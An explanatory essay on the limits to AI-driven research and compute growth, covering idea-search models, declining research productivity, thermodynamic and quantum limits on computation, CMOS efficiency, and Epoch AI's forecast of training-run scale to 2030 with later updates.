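In Jones's example, the best recipe becomes ten times better only if somebody evaluates all 2^100 recipes. At 10^15 recipes a second, that would take 40 million years. Jones answers this objection by saying that researchers can quickly discard most bad recipes, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. This is plausible, but it means the gain depends on how well researchers can recognise bad recipes without testing them.

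If every recipe needs a real test, the budget limits how many can be tested. A laboratory with $1 billion can test a million recipes at $1,000 each, and if recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best will be about 13.8 times as good as the average. Going from 100 ingredients to 1,000 makes no difference, because the laboratory already had more recipes than it could test. Finding a recipe twice as good as that best one would take a trillion tests and cost $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

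A budget that grows tenfold every year would add about 2.3 to the best result each year, so exponential growth in resources would produce only linear growth in quality. Genewein and colleagues describe the same possibility for AI. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, exponential growth in effective compute gives linear progress. If capability is proportional to effective compute, progress is exponential. They say nobody can give a definitive answer, but that performance on many benchmarks has accelerated in recent years.

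A good way of choosing what to test can greatly reduce the money needed to find a good recipe. If the laboratory could discard 99.9% of recipes at no cost without losing the best ones, its million tests would cover a billion recipes, and the best would be about 20.7 times as good as the average. Bazzichi and colleagues describe AI models that make such selections by ranking possible molecules, materials or designs before anyone pays to test them. They also cite evidence that in drug development the benefit is largest for moderately novel drugs and for firms with enough expertise to spot false positives. Predictions are probably less reliable for very unusual drugs because there is less data on similar drugs.

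Recipes that share ingredients may be similar in quality, although Jones's main results assume that each recipe's quality is independent of the others. A cook who has tasted chicken ice cream, for example, doesn't need to try chicken sorbet. This similarity reduces the number of tests needed, because one test gives information about many recipes. It also means that a thousand close variants are equivalent to fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

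Testing an idea takes far more time and resources in some fields than in others. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (Dolgonosov, 2026) argues that verification is becoming scarce, because AI can quickly generate many hypotheses that people may need years to check. In its model, knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, but limited resources and environmental constraints eventually cap the rate of production. The argument about verification is strongest where a test requires patients, factories or long experiments, and weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean.

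### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in practice, defining it as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can produce steady exponential growth.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. The paper measures the research behind this growth by adding up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor companies and equipment makers and dividing it by the earnings of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of chip density stayed roughly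 the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

Every version of the calculation shows a large decline, but its size depends on whose research spending is counted. The narrowest measure of relevant research across the whole industry gives a decline by a factor of 8. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a factor of 352, but that is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of industry research in 1971.

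Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies they examined. They also looked at the whole American economy, because new technologies might make up for diminishing returns in older ones, as when electric power replaced steam. Research effort there had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while the economy's productivity growth rate had fallen by nearly half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes their conclusion that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

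Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, objects to calling this a decline and asks why exponential growth should be the standard of comparison. The 26th doubling adds more than 30 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an average researcher was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point, and write that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

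*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections, including that the measurements are flawed and that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. But the measured pattern is what Jones's model predicts for thin tails. In the simplest version of that model, income per person grows in the long run at the same rate as the number of researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing, income growth would gradually fade.

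### Researchers that can be copied

Training a human researcher takes decades, but an AI system that can do research can be copied as fast as hardware becomes available. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and all the growth goes into running copies of one system, the number of copies grows 18-fold in about 15 months. The semiconductor industry took 43 years to expand its research effort that much. After ten years of such growth, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced systems may each need much more compute.

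*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth in economic growth models like Jones's, because they let the same hardware run more automated researchers. Making each AI system more capable without reducing the compute it needs doesn't add any researchers. In these models, a fixed population of researchers, whether human or automated, cannot sustain exponential growth. Whether AI research could speed itself up enough to overcome this limit depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish.

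Many copies may also end up doing the same work. Human AI researchers already have a similar problem. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that each major advance, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, increased the number of ideas the field could support, but researchers then used up those ideas faster than after the previous advance. The paper's explanation is that researchers who crowd into one approach explore fewer directions than would be expected from their number.

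Evidence from other sciences is mixed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. Some of this difference may arise because productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The paper also reports that AI adoption has narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.63%. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study that suggests the opposite effect on topics. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

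Competition could also push research towards safer combinations. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier for a company to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but leads to larger advances. AI also helps the company's rivals, so new products become obsolete sooner and earn less. When AI does a small share of research tasks, companies may attempt more distant combinations, but beyond a certain share they may turn back to incremental ones. Total knowledge can still grow faster in that case, because small advances arrive more often, but in some simulations companies become so cautious that growth slows.

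## What do the laws of physics allow, and how close are today's chips?

Testing ideas and running copies of a digital mind both take computation. The laws of physics set a minimum for the heat a computer gives off when it erases information, and maximums for how fast it can work and how much it can store. Today's chips fall short of these limits by factors of millions or more, and heat becomes an obstacle long before speed or storage does.

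### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

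The limit exists because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must remain outside the memory. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises their entropy, a measure of how many arrangements they could be in, by k ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat.

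Many ordinary operations erase information as a side effect. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. A result of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses nothing, because the input can always be worked out from the output. Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer corrected this by limiting the requirement to operations that lose information. In 2012 physicists in Lyon tested this with a tiny glass bead that could sit in either of two positions in a laser trap, which made it a one-bit memory. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2.

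### Energy limits speed, and size limits memory

The less energy a quantum system has, the longer it takes to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for this change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains. Splitting the energy among more parts doesn't raise this limit, because each part then runs proportionally slower. The system can reuse the same energy for successive operations.

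Bremermann used a similar limit in his calculation for a computer as heavy as the Earth. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc^2, or 9 × 10^16 joules, and by his limit it could process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised this kind of argument for misreading the uncertainty principle, but the later theorem gives a similar figure, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

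The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy is no longer observable from outside. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the black hole's entropy must increase by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and that area grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size, which limits how much information the object could have contained. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

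### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer limited only by physical law could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. To reach that speed, this "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all its mass into energy. Its memory would then be a ball of radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. It could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows, and change each of them about 10^19 times a second.

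Heat would limit even this machine. It makes occasional errors, and correcting an error means discarding the wrong bit as heat. Lloyd calculates that the laptop's surface can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits a second, so the laptop overheats unless it makes fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate it needs 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary solid matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, or about 10^25 bits in all. The natural forces between nuclei and electrons could change each bit about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations a second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The machine could therefore work only if almost none of its operations erased a bit.

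Real chips are also far from the physical speed limit. A transistor that uses 10^−16 joules to switch could in theory do so in less than 2 × 10^−18 seconds, but real ones take tens of millions of times longer.

The figure of about 10^120 operations for the observable universe comes from the same theorem. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd multiplies the average density of matter, ρ, by c^2 to get the energy in each cubic metre. He then multiplies by (ct)^3, where t is the age of the universe, because this is roughly the volume from which light has had time to reach us. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total, ρc^5t^4/ħ. With a density of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, the total is about 10^120. He puts the memory at 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can also store information, which is uncertain without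 a quantum theory of gravity. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations by 2001.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit would not apply to a computer that never erased information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run this way. One suitable building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, and no information is lost because those two bits are still there.

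The drawback is that unwanted bits pile up. Bennett's solution was to run the program while keeping every intermediate result, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards. The reverse run returns the scratch memory to its starting state without erasing it. Landauer's limit then sets a minimum energy only for supplying the blank memory that holds the answer. The method takes about twice as long as the original program and needs much more memory. A calculation that leaves one spare bit at each of 10^15 steps would fill 125 terabytes, although later versions save space by recomputing some steps.

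Speed is a bigger problem. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) explain in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that running a reversible computer at a finite rate causes a kind of friction, and that the energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A gate that runs ten times slower wastes a tenth as much energy per operation. A computer with a hundred times as many gates, each running ten times slower, could therefore do ten times as many operations per second on the same power. At fixed power, output grows only with the square root of the amount of hardware.

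At recent prices, using more reversible chips at lower speeds to save electricity would lose money. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000. If reversible chips cost the same as an H100, replacing one H100 with ten reversible chips running at a tenth of the speed would save about $2,700 in electricity but add $270,000 in chip costs. The calculation would change if chips became much cheaper while power did not.

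A slower computer also suffers more errors per operation, because heat and quantum effects flip bits at some rate per second. Correcting each error erases information. Bennett and colleagues point out that friction and error correction together waste the least energy at some intermediate speed.

Ordinary chips waste energy because each switching operation throws away the energy of the electric charge on a wire. A reversible chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually and returns most of that energy to a resonator, the electrical counterpart of a pendulum. Researchers built small circuits of this kind in the 1990s. In 2025 the British start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that cut the energy use of simple circuits by at most about half. The company has planned a 2027 processor for running AI models, and its long-term goal is a 4,000-fold improvement, which it expects to take ten to fifteen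 years. The physics of reversible computing is sound, but the measured gains are still tiny compared with those the physics allows.

### Whether a colder computer does better

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer should reduce the energy needed to erase a bit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that a superconducting memory at −269°C flips a bit using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. If that minimum is Landauer's limit at −269°C, each flip takes 2 × 10^−22 joules, about a fourteenth of the limit at room temperature.

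However, a refrigerator has to pump the heat out. Even a perfect one needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule from −269°C to room temperature. Adding that work brings the total to five times the room-temperature limit, which exactly cancels the advantage of the cold. Real refrigerators need several times more work than a perfect one. The memory may still beat ordinary chips by a wide margin, but Amir notes that cooling considerably reduces the claimed million-fold advantage.

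Deep space is cold, at about 3 kelvin, but a computer there can shed heat only by radiating it, and the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A square metre emits about 460 watts at 300 kelvin and 0.046 watts at 30 kelvin. Although each erasure takes a tenth as much energy at 30 kelvin, the same radiator therefore supports only a thousandth as many erasures per second. A colder computer can do more erasures per joule, but it needs a much larger radiator or must run much more slowly.

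Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation could do far more computation with the same energy by waiting until the universe is colder. The faint radiation left over from the big bang cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. The paper suggested that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, as some animals do through a hot summer, and that this is why astronomers have seen no sign of them. Even civilisations with reversible computers would have a reason to wait, since these computers still need energy to obtain blank memory and correct errors.

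Bennett and colleagues reply that the scarce resource is negentropy, or room for more disorder. A system's negentropy is the difference between its entropy and the most it could have, and one bit of it can erase one bit of memory at any temperature. Suppose a civilisation owns a hot object and a cold one. An engine running between them can supply the work for erasing bits and put the resulting entropy into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. None of the heat has to go into the background radiation, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for that radiation to cool. The original argument holds only if the store of energy can provide work but cannot absorb entropy, and the universe is full of objects that can absorb it.

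Waiting does help in their model once a civilisation has taken over all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. The number of erasures this matter can power is proportional to T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T), where T_R is the matter's temperature and T is the background's. If the background cools from a tenth of the matter's temperature to a hundredth, this expression rises from 6.7 to 94. But the civilisation has to let the temperature difference build up before using it. If it exploits each small drop in temperature as it happens, it gets almost nothing, because the yield of a drop is proportional to the square of its size. Halving the size of the drops doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total yield halves.

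The reply seems right about the present universe, which is far from a uniform temperature. But it doesn't affect Sandberg and colleagues' more basic conclusion that a civilisation with finite resources can perform only a finite number of irreversible operations, because the background's final temperature is above absolute zero.

### The distance from Landauer's limit

Comparing a chip with Landauer's limit requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. Davidson and colleagues reason that a FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the maximum is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that today's chips achieve about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

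Their figure for today's chips is slightly too high. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP per second, or 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, not counting a shortcut that works only when half the numbers are zero. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 4.5 × 10^15 at 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10^12 per joule, and gets close to 10^13 only with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B200 is therefore about seven million times below the ceiling, which widens the gap only slightly, from 6.5 to 6.8 orders of magnitude.

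Most of the gap comes from the energy each switch uses and the number of switches per FLOP. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a typical 10% of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Each switch, including its share of the wiring, uses about 5 × 10^−17 joules, or 17,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The chip makes about 7,400 switches for every 8-bit FLOP, so each FLOP uses about 125 million times the minimum for one bit. Davidson and colleagues allow ten times that minimum.

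No conventional chip could close this gap completely, because switches that use only kT ln 2 would be unreliable. The chance that random heat pushes a switch over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E is kT ln 2. To limit an H100 to about one such error a year, the barrier would have to be about 90 times higher. Ho and colleagues similarly allow one or two extra orders of magnitude for reliability.

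Arithmetic with ordinary gates also erases more than ten bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch each time. A circuit for 8-bit numbers needs about four times as many, so about 120 would switch. With reliable switches and no losses in the wiring, it could perform between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, roughly 5,000 to 50,000 times as many as a B200. Reaching the full factor of seven million would take partly reversible circuits, which avoid erasing bits partway through a multiplication.

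Davidson and colleagues assume that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. For a brain running at 20 watts for thirty years, that is about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, roughly ten times the figure for a B200. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to. If it is about right, the brain is also hundreds of thousands of times below the ceiling, so evolution is a poor guide to how efficient a mind could become.

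### What present chip technology can still gain

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, in which transistors charge and discharge wires. Ho and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how energy-efficient this technology can become. In their model, the transistors use Q × N joules per FLOP, where N is the number of transistors that switch and Q is the heat each one gives off when it does. Each transistor that switches also charges at least one wire, and the wires use another C × L × N × V^2 joules. Here C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

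Nobody knows the best achievable values, so Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew each one at random from a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. They assume that the energy per FLOP rises with the square of a number's length in bits, so the figure for 16-bit numbers is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10^14. An H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 at 16 bits, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the room for improvement could reasonably be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The newer B200 is already about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

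| | 8-bit FLOP per joule | Compared with a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 0.6 times |
| B200 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Limit of CMOS, from Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 | 260 times |
| Bare multiplier with reliable switches, no wires | 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 | 5,000 to 50,000 times |
| Landauer's limit, from Davidson and colleagues | 3 × 10^19 | 7 million times |

The energy efficiency of graphics chips such as the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, so CMOS would reach its efficiency limit in the early 2040s. Progress would probably slow before then, as each remaining gain became harder.

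Wires are the main reason that the efficiency limit for CMOS is so much lower than Landauer's. In Ho and colleagues' table of energy use, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules). Sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from the separate memory chips takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much energy as about 500 FLOPs.

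The energy needed to move a bit depends on the length of the wire, because the chip has to charge all of it. A smaller transistor needs less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire has had about the same capacitance since at least 2007, and larger chips contain more wire, now kilometres of it. Better insulation between wires could lower the capacitance by at most a factor of about four. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays the signal.

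Lowering the voltage helps more, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy by a factor of 12. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would then be only four times its current when off. Ho and colleagues think that correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.

The energy needed to move data affects how companies run AI models. To produce one token for one user, a model with 100 billion active 8-bit parameters has to read 800 billion bits from memory, which takes about 4 joules. The arithmetic takes about 0.03 joules, at 0.15 picojoules per FLOP. Companies therefore process requests from many users together, so that the chip can use each parameter many times after reading it once. Faster arithmetic alone would do little to speed up a model when most of its running time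 is spent moving data. Constantin reports in *The Transistor Cliff* that over twenty years the peak arithmetic speed of processors rose 90,000-fold, while the rate at which memory chips could deliver data rose only 30-fold.

Constantin also argued, in about 2023, that heat noise and the wavelength of the light used to print circuits would end the shrinking of transistors within a decade. Manufacturers can respond by stacking them. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip with nearly 100 billion stacked transistors in the area of a fingernail. IBM calls it "sub-1 nanometer", but if the fingernail is 150 square millimetres, each transistor has an area about 39 nanometres across, compared with about 100 on an H100. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the chip is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's previous generation and could reach the market within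 five years. Greene (2026), in *'This is the next jump in technology'*, reports that it uses 70% less energy. Lee's figure means efficiency improves by a factor of up to 1.7, while Greene's means a factor of 3.3. A 207-fold improvement would take about ten steps of 1.7 or between four and five steps of 3.3.

The estimate for CMOS excludes several technologies that could go further, including reversible circuits, analog chips, optical connections, and designs that compute inside the memory so that data barely has to move. *The physics of novel computation* (Perkowitz, 2026) surveys other physics-inspired alternatives. According to Constantin, the channels that carry light cannot be much narrower than its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, so optical switches cannot be packed as densely as transistors.

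### Energy per bit learned

FLOP per joule measures arithmetic, but a digital mind could waste most of its arithmetic. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* instead proposes measuring learning, by how many bits about the structure of its environment a machine adds to its memory per joule. If the machine reuses a fixed amount of memory, each new bit it keeps must eventually replace an old one, so the ceiling is the same as for erasure, 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature.

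The ceiling doesn't apply if blank memory comes from outside. A reversible circuit that runs slowly enough can copy any number of bits into memory that contains only zeros while producing arbitrarily little heat. Preparing those zeros took energy, but that energy isn't counted. A claim that a machine learns using almost no energy should therefore include the energy used to prepare its memory.

As an example, the paper compares two small language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode an average token of a test text, and the smaller one needs 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves 450 million bits, but training it took about 4.4 billion joules more. Dividing the bits saved by the extra energy gives about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. However, the choice of a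 billion tokens is arbitrary, and a test text a thousand times longer would give 100 bits per joule.

A check that doesn't depend on the test text gives a similar answer. At 8 bits per parameter, Qwen3-8B can hold at most 6.4 × 10^10 bits. Training it took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 8.5 × 10^11 joules at 2 trillion FLOP per joule. That is at most 0.075 bits per joule, even if every bit is useful, and about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP for each bit the model could have kept. By this measure, the learning method accounts for more of the gap to the physical limit than the chips do, although we can't tell from Landauer's limit how much of that computation a better method could avoid.

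### The heat the Earth can shed

Enough computing would also warm the planet. Zhu and Zhu point out that solar and wind power only redirect heat that the Earth receives anyway, while fossil and nuclear power add new heat, and that the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. They don't calculate a maximum, but one can be roughly estimated from the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Adding 1% to that would warm the planet by about 0.6°C, before any climate feedbacks, and would take about 60 times humanity's present energy use. B200 chips running at their peak rate on that much power could perform about fifty batches of 10^26 FLOP every second, and each batch is about as much computing as the largest training runs use.

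Moving computers into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but in a vacuum they could lose heat only by radiation. A one-gigawatt data centre at 300 kelvin would need about 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, or at most about 10 billion watts. If this power use doubled every year, it would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 17 years.

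## How fast can chips and electricity be added?

Physics allows far better chips than today's, but a developer planning a training run for 2028 can use only the chips, memory and electricity that suppliers can deliver by then. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether these supplies could keep up with the largest training runs, whose compute was growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The increase in compute from GPT-2, which could write only rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4 was about as large.

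### The forecast made in 2024

Epoch AI examined four constraints: electricity, chips, training data, and delays inside the computers. For electricity and chips, it projected the total supply, estimated the share that one developer could put into a single run, and calculated how many FLOP that share would give in two to nine months on 2030 hardware. Many of the inputs were guesses, so it gave each one a plausible range and combined the ranges by random sampling. Training data had the widest range of the four. The results for the other three are below, with chips counted in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power).

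| Constraint | Available to one training run by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Delays | nine months at most | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 draws about 1,700 watts, including its share of the networking, cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about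 6 gigawatts (GW). US data centres used about 20 GW in total in 2024.

Few places can supply 6 GW to one customer. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had 5 GW spread over nearly 300 data centres. A developer can avoid this problem by splitting a run between sites. Each site processes part of every batch of text, and the sites combine their corrections to the model before starting the next batch. Epoch AI estimated that American data centres could grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of it for one run, that run would get about 8 GW.

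Signal delay over long distances leaves time for much larger training runs. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update to the model needs two trips. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million updates, enough for a run 300 times larger than the one in the forecast. Sending all the corrections for an update takes longer. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, it would take about five seconds through a single 2024 network switch, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can raise that limit by installing many switches and fibres side by side, which costs little compared with the chips.

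### Packaging, memory and the latency wall

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could print many more AI processors than it could finish. The two million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chip. But TSMC also has to join each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This step, called advanced packaging, needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers (the discs that chips are cut from) a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a year later. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory output until 2026. Based on these two bottlenecks, Epoch AI projected that AI chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its central estimate was that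 a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, more than the forecast required.

Even an unlimited supply of chips would not remove the limit on training speed that the study calls the latency wall. Each batch of text must pass through a model's layers in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the corrections, because each layer needs the output of the one before. Splitting a layer's work among more chips makes the arithmetic faster, but starting the calculations and exchanging results still takes at least 120 microseconds per layer for the two passes together. Larger batches reduce the number of passes, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves the model.

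Suppose a developer trains a model with 700 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 60 million tokens. To finish the roughly 230 million batches in nine months, the computers have a tenth of a second for each batch, which is enough for about 850 layers. The whole run takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP. A much larger model would have more layers and need more batches, so it could not finish in time. Epoch AI allowed for slower connections between servers and for larger batches, and put the limit on the size of a training run at 3 × 10^30 FLOP or more, at least 15 times the size of the run it considered feasible by 2030. Different wiring or models with fewer layers could raise the limit.

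According to the study, electricity would probably run short first and chips second. But electricity would also be easier to expand, the study found, because more companies can build power stations than can make advanced chips.

### What has happened since

Chip supply has grown about as fast as the study projected. The study assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's, which would multiply the computing power of new chips by 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The actual factor since 2024 has been 2.5, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

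The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business and has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the giant sites operating in 2028 are probably already under construction or at least planned in detail.

Colossus 2 could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months if its chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the same time would need about 21 million H100-equivalents, which is 14 times as many as Colossus 2 has and about as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the requirement, but Hyperion would still be too small, so a run of this size in 2030 would need much larger sites or several sites working together.

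Power capacity is growing faster than the 2024 study assumed, at least for the leading company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The study's central estimate gave the largest American developer about 10 GW in 2030, so OpenAI would pass that about three years early if its plans succeed.

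It is harder to tell whether training runs are still keeping pace with the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but its data on closed models has been limited since early 2025. The forecast was about what would be feasible, and developers may find better uses for their chips than one enormous run.

### Why training cannot keep outgrowing the chip supply

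If training compute grows fivefold a year while the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, developers have to make up the remaining factor of two each year. They can make training runs longer or use a larger share of the world's chips, but both options have limits.

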